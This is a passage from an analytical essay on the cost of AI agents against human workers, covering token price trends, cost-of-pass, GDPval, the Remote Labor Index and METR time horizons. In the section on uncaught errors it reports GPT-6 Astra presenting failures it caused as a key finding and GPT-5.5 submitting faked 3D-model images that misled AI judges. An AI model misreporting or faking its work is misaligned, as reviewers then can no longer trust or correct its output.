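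Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline with a different method. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost changed over time among models with equal scores, keeping only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a set of competition math problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs and the closest of the three to paid work, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year. That estimate is weak because it used only 13 data points, and its range ran from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

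The same paper reports that while a fixed score became cheaper, the cost of running the best model available at the time on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If the price of running a model falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

Buyers also have to switch models to get most of the savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and measured each model's capability from its benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token from the same model fell about 7% a year. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimated that prices fell about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. All of that decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and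 Zhu estimated no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu's 40% a year is a far slower decline than Epoch AI's 13-fold. One reason is that Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach a score. Another is that Zhu's index of token prices misses any saving from using fewer tokens, while Epoch AI allowed the amount of reasoning and the token budget to vary. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but the data for this rely on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says these data cannot be used to test Epoch AI's result.

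Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money, rather than cheaper technology, may explain part of the fall in prices. This objection should apply less to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because many firms compete to host them and their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year among open models alone, nearly as fast as among all models. On the mathematics problems, however, it fell 4.7-fold a year among open models and 12-fold overall, so subsidies or falling profit margins may explain much of the difference.

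The next table extends each trend by one year for the invented job, on the bold assumption that trends from benchmarks apply to it.

| Trend | Token cost of one attempt, a year later | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance, Epoch AI | $0.19 | 0.3% |
| Fixed performance, Gundlach and colleagues | $0.25 to $0.50 | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| Price per token adjusted for capability, Zhu | $1.50 | 2.5% |
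| Best available model, Gundlach and colleagues | $7.50 to $45 | 12.5% to 75% |

The different estimates of how fast prices fall change the cost here by at most $1.31 per attempt, which is small next to a $60 task. Whether the job needs the best model matters much more. If this year's model is good enough, the token cost soon becomes trivial. If the employer always upgrades to the best model available, tokens could cost nearly as much as the person within a year or two.

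### Why bills rise while prices fall

A bill is price times quantity, and customers have been using many more tokens. Part of the increase comes from longer tasks. In the 20-step example, each call sends the whole history, so doubling the number of steps to 40 about quadruples the total, from 504,000 tokens to nearly 2 million. Caching makes the cost rise less steeply but doesn't remove the effect. Newer models also reason at greater length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues think that larger models and longer reasoning explain why the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose in their data, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply.

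Customers also run more agents. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, splitting a task among several agents multiplied its cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A thousand subagents that each used as many tokens as one attempt in the invented job would cost $2,500.

For most companies, tokens are still a small expense next to staff. *ACEM* cites figures from Anthropic showing that its coding tool, Claude Code, typically costs about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. At $60 an hour, a developer costs $480 a day, so the tokens add less than 3%. It also cites a 2026 forecast by the research firm Gartner, in which nearly a quarter of surveyed technology leaders were spending $200 to $500 per developer per month on coding tokens, and about 6% were spending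 over $2,000.

Gartner projects that these costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, as companies move from subscription chat assistants to autonomous agents billed by use. If a developer costs about $10,000 a month, a company now spending $200 to $500 a month per developer would have to spend 20 to 50 times as much. That is possible if each developer runs many agents, but token use would have to rise enormously while the price of a given capability keeps falling.

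Some teams already spend more on compute than on employees. Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, told Axios that his team's compute costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, April 2026). Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, told *The New York Times* that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Some heavy users had monthly bills above $150,000, and engineers called competing to use the most tokens "tokenmaxxing". *The Information* reported that Uber's engineers used up the company's 2026 AI budget within a few months, largely on Claude Code.

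Uber underestimated demand, but Landymore gives neither the size of the budget nor the payroll, so the case does not show that AI cost Uber more than its engineers. Catanzaro compared compute costs with staff costs, but he leads a research team at a chip company. His team may use compute for experiments and model training, which no employee could do by hand, as well as for agents that write code.

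None of these cases shows that AI costs more than a person for the same work. Suppose the firm in the invented job spent as much on tokens as on staff. At $2.50 an attempt, it would buy 24 attempts at one-hour tasks for every $60 hour of staff time. Each attempt would still cost only about 4% as much as having a person attempt the task. Whether the firm had spent its money well would depend on how many attempts produced good work and whether it needed that work. Engineers who compete to use the most tokens will run up large bills even if each attempt is cheap.

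Low bills are just as hard to interpret. A developer who spends $13 a day on AI may be getting a day's work from it, or may be asking it a few questions and doing everything else by hand.

### When to count tokens

The token is the right unit for a budget because sellers charge by the token. A firm can estimate its token charge, though not its other costs, by multiplying the tokens its past tasks used by current prices. Its own records are a better guide than a published average because usage varies so much between tasks and models. Given the 30-fold differences between runs, it should budget for a range. *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on everyday tasks, estimates its costs this way and cautions that they exclude infrastructure and unrecorded retries and may differ from the invoice. Large customers may also get discounts on published prices.

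Tokens are also useful for tracking efficiency when the model and the kind of work stay the same. If tokens per task double in a month, the agents may be repeating themselves, or a software change may have stopped the cache from working. Either problem would show up in the token records before anyone noticed it in the quality of the work.

Token counts mislead when the tokens being compared don't buy the same thing. They cannot rank two models that need different amounts of text for the same task, and they have no direct human equivalent, although some forecasters convert human thought into tokens to estimate how many workers an AI system could match. Comparing by token can also favor a setting that does worse work. On one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent given only the original bug report fixed the problem 47% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 99% at the higher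 ones. A manager who looked only at token use would have chosen the lowest setting.

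## Comparing by finished task

A manager choosing between reasoning settings needs to know the cost per accepted task, which includes more than the price of an attempt.

### The cost of a correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the simplest version of the calculation. Cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

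Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate works because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. In the invented job, an attempt costs $2.50 and succeeds 60% of the time, so a correct result costs $4.17, or 7% of the person's $60. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

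Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of solving a problem with each of ten models from 2024 and early 2025, assuming that a human expert would do any problem the expert could solve for less than the model. Adding two-digit numbers cost $0.00005 a problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. But o1 was cheaper on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The average problem there cost $2.85 with o1 and the expert, compared with $15.33 with Llama and the expert, because the expert had to solve far more of the problems when working with Llama.

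The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first try, but failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran AI models three times each on 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of its 63 runs for $75, or $1.29 per solved run. Three of its five failures came from a single task, which it never solved. If each run had failed independently about 8% of the time, there would have been only a 1% chance of the model failing all three runs of any task, so paying for more tries at that task would probably have wasted money.

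Erol and colleagues estimate a separate success rate for each problem, so that problems the AI has almost no chance of solving go to the expert. An employer who knows only that the AI gets 60% of its work right cannot tell which problems those are.

Cost-of-pass also leaves out the cost of checking the work. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but someone has to read a contract or a market analysis to judge its quality.

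### Adding the check and the redo

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues add the missing costs. An expert tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough:

expected cost = attempt + check + (1 − p) × cost of a person doing the task

For the invented job this gives

$2.50 + $15 + 0.4 × $60 = $41.50

Using the AI therefore costs 69% as much as having people do all the work, compared with 4% when only tokens are counted. Over a month, the firm spends $41,500 instead of $60,000 and needs 650 hours of staff time instead of 1,000. Tokens make up 6% of the $41,500.

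| Change to the invented job | Cost per accepted task | Saving against $60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41.50 | $18.50 |
| Token price falls tenfold | $39.25 | $20.75 |
| Checking takes half as long | $34.00 | $26.00 |
| Failures take 30 minutes to repair instead of a full redo | $29.50 | $30.50 |
| Acceptance rises to 90% | $23.50 | $36.50 |
| Acceptance falls to 25% | $62.50 | −$2.50 |

A tenfold fall in the token price saves only $2.25 a task. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a fall of that size takes less than a year. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 90% saves $18, so cheaper tokens help mainly when the firm uses them to get better results. Doubling the tokens used per attempt adds $2.50 to the cost, which the firm recovers if acceptance rises by a little over four percentage points.

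An AI attempt and its check cost $17.50 and save $60 if the work is accepted, so the AI is more expensive than the person when its acceptance rate is below $17.50 ÷ $60, or about 29%. By the same calculation, a retry is worthwhile if the task still has a better than 29% chance of success after the AI has already failed it. If retries always succeeded 60% of the time, the firm could keep going until one worked and pay $17.50 ÷ 0.6, or $29.17, per task, but the Rails results are a reason to doubt that the success rate would hold.

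Which human worker you compare against matters less once the AI's cost includes checking and repair. At $22 an hour, the rate on the *Remote Labor Index*, the AI costs 76% as much as the worker, and at $80 an hour it costs 68% as much. Counting only tokens, the figures would be 11% and 3%. With checking and repair included, the ratio changes little because most of the AI's cost is human time, which rises and falls in price with the worker's hourly rate.

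### Expert work in 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues applied these formulas to measured results. They picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector they picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total pay. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. Experts in the same occupation compared the AI's deliverable with the human's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. Two experts agreed on the better deliverable 71% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

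The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each OpenAI model was than an unaided expert. A figure below 1 means using the model was slower or more expensive.

| Model | Wins against the expert | Raw speed | Speed, one try | Raw cost | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
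| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

An expert's work cost $361 per task on average, and GPT-5's cost about 76 cents. But reviewing GPT-5's work cost $86, and having an expert redo the 61% of tasks it did not win added an average of $220 per task, for a total of $307. GPT-4o had the lowest raw cost in the table, about one-eleventh of GPT-5's, but it won so rarely that a firm using it would spend $402 per task, more than the expert's work alone would cost. A model has to win 24% of these tasks for the firm to break even.

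These results probably underrate the AI. The formula sends a task back to the expert whenever the AI's version fails to beat the expert's, but employers will often accept work that is good enough. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An employer who rejected only those would redo at most 18% of all tasks and pay an average of about $151 per task, making GPT-5 about 2.4 times cheaper than the expert. They also note that reviewers get quicker with practice and can adjust their instructions between tries, but their formula for repeated tries leaves out both effects.

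All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better work. But even a model that never failed would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert if each result needed an $86 review. In the invented job, the model could be at most just over 3.4 times cheaper, because the check and the tokens together cost $17.50.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues measures the automation rate, which is the share of whole freelance projects that an AI agent completes acceptably. The agent gets a freelancer's original brief and input files, for work such as game development, architecture or data analysis. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

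When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had barely moved. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, about twice the next model's score, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the index. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

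Better models do not account for the whole rise. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, gave its agents a new working method. One agent does the project while another plays a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. The center credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. It allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 a project and the other models up to $50. (Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would still leave it at 14.6%.)

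At $150 an attempt, token costs are no longer negligible. The average project cost $633 with a freelancer, so a client who paid the full $150 would need a 24% acceptance rate to break even, not counting time spent checking the work. Fable 5's 16.1% would have fallen short. If Fable 5.2 cost the same, its 41.3% would bring the expected cost to $522 a project, including the freelancer's fee for the projects it failed, and leave $111 a project for checking. But the average is misleading because half of the projects cost $200 or less, and a $150 attempt at a $200 project has to succeed three times in four to break even.

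The early successes were also on the cheaper projects. According to Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home*, no agent had earned more than $1,810 of the projects' total value of $143,991 when the index launched. That is 1.3% of the money, about half the percentage of projects that the best agent completed successfully.

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of savings called autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one. It excludes the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which attempts succeeded. Autoflation therefore gives the saving for a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI can do, and most buyers would save less.

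### Epoch AI's own work

Office staff learn on the job much of what a freelancer would be told in a brief. Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. But Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. The models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding than on ones that took judgement. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples to follow, it included too much information.

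Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met the employee standard either. They included the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark performance.

If the firm accepted none of the AI's drafts, the invented job would cost $77.50 a task, since the firm would pay for the attempt, the check and the full hour of human work. That figure is too high if the draft gives the person a head start. A draft that always needs work still saves money if the repair takes less than 42.5 minutes. If a 65% score meant that 35% of the work was left, the repair would take 21 minutes and the task would cost $38.50. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the score that way, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. For instance, the models could suggest promising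 research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

Epoch AI's result also depends on which tasks stayed in the test. The organisation removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task the AI masters will keep showing that AI cannot do the rest. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation, so it is weak evidence about offices in general. It is better evidence that an AI can earn a high partial score without finishing any task.

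### Errors that nobody catches

The formulas assume that the checker spots every failure. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have accepted the result.

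Such mistakes may get harder to spot as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of office tasks in which weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones "fail more quietly", meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that can be found only by combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, the best performer, fully solved 3% of the tasks and cost over $31 per task attempted, which implies more than $1,000 per task fully solved.

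Suppose the checker in the invented job misses one failure in ten. The firm then uses four wrong results in every hundred, and pays $39.10 a task plus 4% of whatever a mistake costs. If a mistake costs more than about $520, the AI is more expensive than a person who makes none. People do make mistakes, so a real comparison should include the cost of mistakes on both sides. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of catastrophic mistakes out of their calculation. About 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, which is fewer than 2% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed every one, an average cost of about $3,000 each would cancel the $54 a task that GPT-5 saves.

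Using another AI as the checker would be cheap, but AI judges can overestimate how often newer models succeed. For the *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety calibrated AI judges on older models and then tried them on newer ones. 新智元 reports that the judges ranked the models roughly correctly but put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

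The amount of checking worth paying for depends on the acceptance rate. In the invented job, if the checker catches every mistake, checking each result is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $97.50. That threshold rises to $210 at 90% acceptance and $1,560 at 99%. For many routine tasks, it makes sense to stop checking every result once the AI is reliable enough. Even if reliability has risen slowly, the cost per task can then drop suddenly from about $18 to $2.50 plus the cost of occasional mistakes, and the price of tokens starts to matter again.

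### Instructions, and work that is not a task

Both benchmarks begin after someone has described the work. GDPval puts the full context into the request. For the *Remote Labor Index*, freelancers supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing and excluded projects that required talking to a client. In an office, writing the brief is part of the cost. If each task in the invented job took 18.5 minutes longer to explain to the AI than to a colleague, the saving would be gone. Instructions that serve all 1,000 tasks are a set-up cost and add little to each.

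Some work never takes the form of a task with a deliverable. GDPval leaves out anything that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or communication between people. In February 2026 Epoch AI concluded that progress on such benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A speaker on the podcast Justified Posteriors argues that AI may write the report or the presentation, but much of knowledge work is coordinating with other people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is one task among many.

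Splitting a task off from a job can also move work outside the comparison. An analyst who writes a report learns the material and can answer questions about it at the next meeting. If an AI writes it, the analyst has to study the report before the meeting, which takes longer than checking that it is acceptable. In the invented job, the AI frees 350 hours a month, about two of the six posts, but any time staff spend studying its work would reduce that saving.

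## How cost changes as tasks get longer

Every task in the invented job takes a person one hour. A two-day task costs more whoever does it, but the AI's cost per accepted task can rise faster than the person's, because AI fails more often on longer tasks and may need a much larger budget to finish them.

### The time horizon

To find an AI's time horizon, METR runs the AI six times on each of the tasks it has human times for, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the results, and METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

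log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p). A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how far the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% time horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂(t) = α ÷ β. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A model's two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

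GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. A few months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's introduction to its interview with David Rein. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that long, and the model could do most of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

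METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in *The Information*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

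The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those times were consistently wrong by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold rise in the horizon also means much less between 3 and 30 minutes, where tasks are almost equally hard for AI, than between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

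Horizons are probably much shorter on ordinary work than on benchmarks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them, and models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of what works out at about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from Epoch AI's capability index, not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but such objections would have to explain a very large gap.

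### Ord's hourly rate

A longer horizon is of little use to an employer if the AI costs more than a person would for the same task. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He notes that over seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If the cost of a task grows at the same rate as its length, the AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster, the horizon trend becomes what Ord calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what AI can do regardless of cost.

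METR's total spending on a model could not settle the question. METR gives agents enough tokens for their performance to level off, and sometimes many times more than that. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches at different budgets per task, and calculated

hourly cost = budget per task ÷ time horizon reached with that budget

The hours are human hours, so the result can be compared directly with a wage. On METR's chart, a person's line is nearly straight, since eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. Ord calls the point where an agent's hourly cost is lowest its sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less task length. He places the saturation point where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that the budget must rise 10% to lengthen the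 horizon by 1%. He says the one-tenth threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Cheaper point | More expensive point |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | $120 an hour at best | Roughly the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its final plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks, its limit) |

For GPT-5, the figures imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is about 24 times the budget for a task less than three times as long. At its limit, o3 would cost $525 for work that an engineer would do for $180, and it would still fail half the time.

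Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concludes that there is "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that real use of AI agents will fall increasingly behind METR's trend. He cautions that the chart covers few models, and that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one, o1, so the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower.

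### Longer tasks or more compute

An AI system can cost more to run simply because it is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

Suppose one model does one-hour tasks for $2 and its successor does four-hour tasks for $8. The AI's cost per task has quadrupled, but so has the cost of a person paid $60 an hour, so the AI costs about 3% as much as the person in both cases. Developers could repeat this kind of progress indefinitely without making AI uneconomic. Suppose instead that the successor needs $80 for the four-hour task. It then costs a third as much as the person, and another tenfold rise relative to the human price would make it more expensive than the person. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for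 the second case and suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though the charts in its post use made-up data.

Both kinds of increase are probably happening. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. That rise must be inference scaling, since the benchmark's tasks did not get longer. But the cost started far below what a person would charge, so it could rise a long way before it mattered to an employer.

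### A reply using METR's data

A critic of Ord tested the question on METR's published runs in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and divided it by the human cost of the task. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the median cost ratio for current leading models was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

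The critic also calculated an "affordable" horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. With caps from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost, affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap.

Ord's much higher figures come partly from his formula. The budget in METR's chart is a limit on what the agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost less. Raising the limit lets the agent finish some tasks far longer than its horizon, and because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, those successes raise the horizon. Ord divides a limit large enough for the longest tasks by the much shorter horizon. For GPT-5, this amounts to dividing the price of a four-hour task by 1.6 hours. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method uses the budget at which its horizon reaches that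 range, which is more than $10. Across models, the critic found that the method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

The 3% figure is biased in the other direction because it counts only successes. If an agent solves five tasks for $1 each and spends $20 on each of five others before failing, its median successful run costs $1, but the buyer has paid $105 for five results, or $21 each. When the critic included failures, the median ratio rose for OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. It changed little for most other models, and no upward trend appeared.

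The spending caps answer this objection better than the medians do. Under a cap of one thirty-second, no attempt can cost more than 3.1% of the human price. If half the attempts succeed, the tokens for each success cost at most 6.25% of the human price, including failed attempts.

The ratios have other limits. For most runs, the critic had only total token counts and priced them at the average of each model's input and output rates. This could overstate the cost of runs that used mostly cached input, although the estimates were close on the few tasks for which METR had recorded exact costs. The agents also ran on different software, which affects how many tokens they use. A program scored every result, so the ratios leave out human checking, which makes up most of the cost in the invented job.

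I think the critic has the stronger argument about token prices, although Ord was right that METR's headline horizons depend on generous budgets. In the critic's data, GPT-5's horizon grew from about 2 hours to 3.5 as the limit rose above $10, mainly because the model finished more tasks of 4 to 16 hours. But an engineer at $120 an hour would charge $480 for even a four-hour task, so $10 is only about 2% of the human cost.

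### When retries cost more than the person

A cost ratio of 3% near the horizon does not guarantee a low cost on longer tasks. One way to estimate the cost there is to assume that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work, as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every hour. Ord proposed this model in separate work in 2025. If H is the 50% time horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

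p = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

A task twice as long as the horizon succeeds a quarter of the time, and one three times as long an eighth of the time. If the buyer keeps retrying until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt costs a fraction r of what a person would charge, the expected cost relative to the person is the cost-of-pass divided by the human price:

cost ratio per success = r × 2^(t ÷ H)

| Task length, in horizons | Chance of success | Expected attempts | Cost ratio if each attempt costs 3% | Cost ratio if each attempt costs 0.3% |
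|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 96% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64 | 192% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 256 | 768% | 77% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 512 | 1,536% | 154% |

Retries start to cost more than the person when a task is longer than log₂(1 ÷ 0.03), or about 5.1, horizons. A tenfold fall in price raises this break-even point by log₂(10), or about 3.3 horizons, to 8.4. Doubling the horizon instead raises it further, to 10.1 of the old horizons. If the cost of a given performance kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, a tenfold fall would take about 11 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow eightfold in the same time.

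The break-even point in hours depends heavily on which horizon is right for the work. In this model, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 83 hours and a break-even point of 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the figure Naam's comparison implies for OpenAI's own work, gives a break-even point of about three hours.

Checking the AI's work further shortens the longest task for which it is cheaper than a person. In the invented job, the AI succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, which in this model means a horizon of about 81 minutes. If tokens are the only cost, the AI is cheaper for tasks of up to 6.2 hours. If each attempt also needs a check that takes a quarter as long as the task, the limit drops to 2.4 hours. With checking included, a tenfold fall in token prices raises the limit to only 2.7 hours, while halving the checking time raises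 it to 3.5 hours.

### Are retries independent?

The Rails results gave one reason to doubt that runs are independent, and METR's data give a stronger one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, six runs would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length.

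This makes retrying much less effective. Suppose that GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the remaining third half the time. The first attempt succeeds 50% of the time, as in the model. If it fails, the second succeeds only 17% of the time, and if that fails too, the third succeeds only 10% of the time. By the fifth attempt, the chance of success is slightly below 3%, so trying again isn't worthwhile even if an attempt costs only 3% of the human price. The cheapest approach is to stop after four attempts and give the remaining 35% of tasks to a person. The average task then costs 42% of the human price, compared with the 6% in the table.

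The same clustering also helps a buyer with tasks well beyond the horizon. The constant-failure model gives every task five horizons long the same 3% chance of success, but an agent may solve a few of them reliably and the rest never. A buyer who can tell which tasks the agent will solve, or who tries each task once and can identify the successes at low cost, may save money on work that would not be worth attempting under the model.

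The predicted steep rise in cost also depends on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In METR's formula, the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time task length doubles, so success rates on long tasks decline much more slowly than that prediction assumes. If the odds halved with each doubling, the agent would succeed at 17% of tasks five horizons long. With independent retries, a success would cost 18% of the human price, and the agent would break even at about 32 horizons. If prices fell tenfold, the break-even length would exceed 300 horizons. Few tasks are long enough to show which curve fits better at those lengths, particularly for the newest models, so the claim that cheaper tokens barely extend AI's range is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem.

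Splitting a long task into pieces can also lower its cost. In the constant-failure model, a task four horizons long costs 48% of the human price when attempted whole, but only 6% when split into four pieces of one horizon each. METR counts work as a long task only if it cannot be trivially divided, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Splitting a real long task requires someone who understands it well enough to define the pieces and check each one. If checking each attempt at a piece takes a quarter of the time a human would need to do that piece, the four pieces together cost 56% of the human price, before counting the time spent planning them.

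### The expenditure horizon

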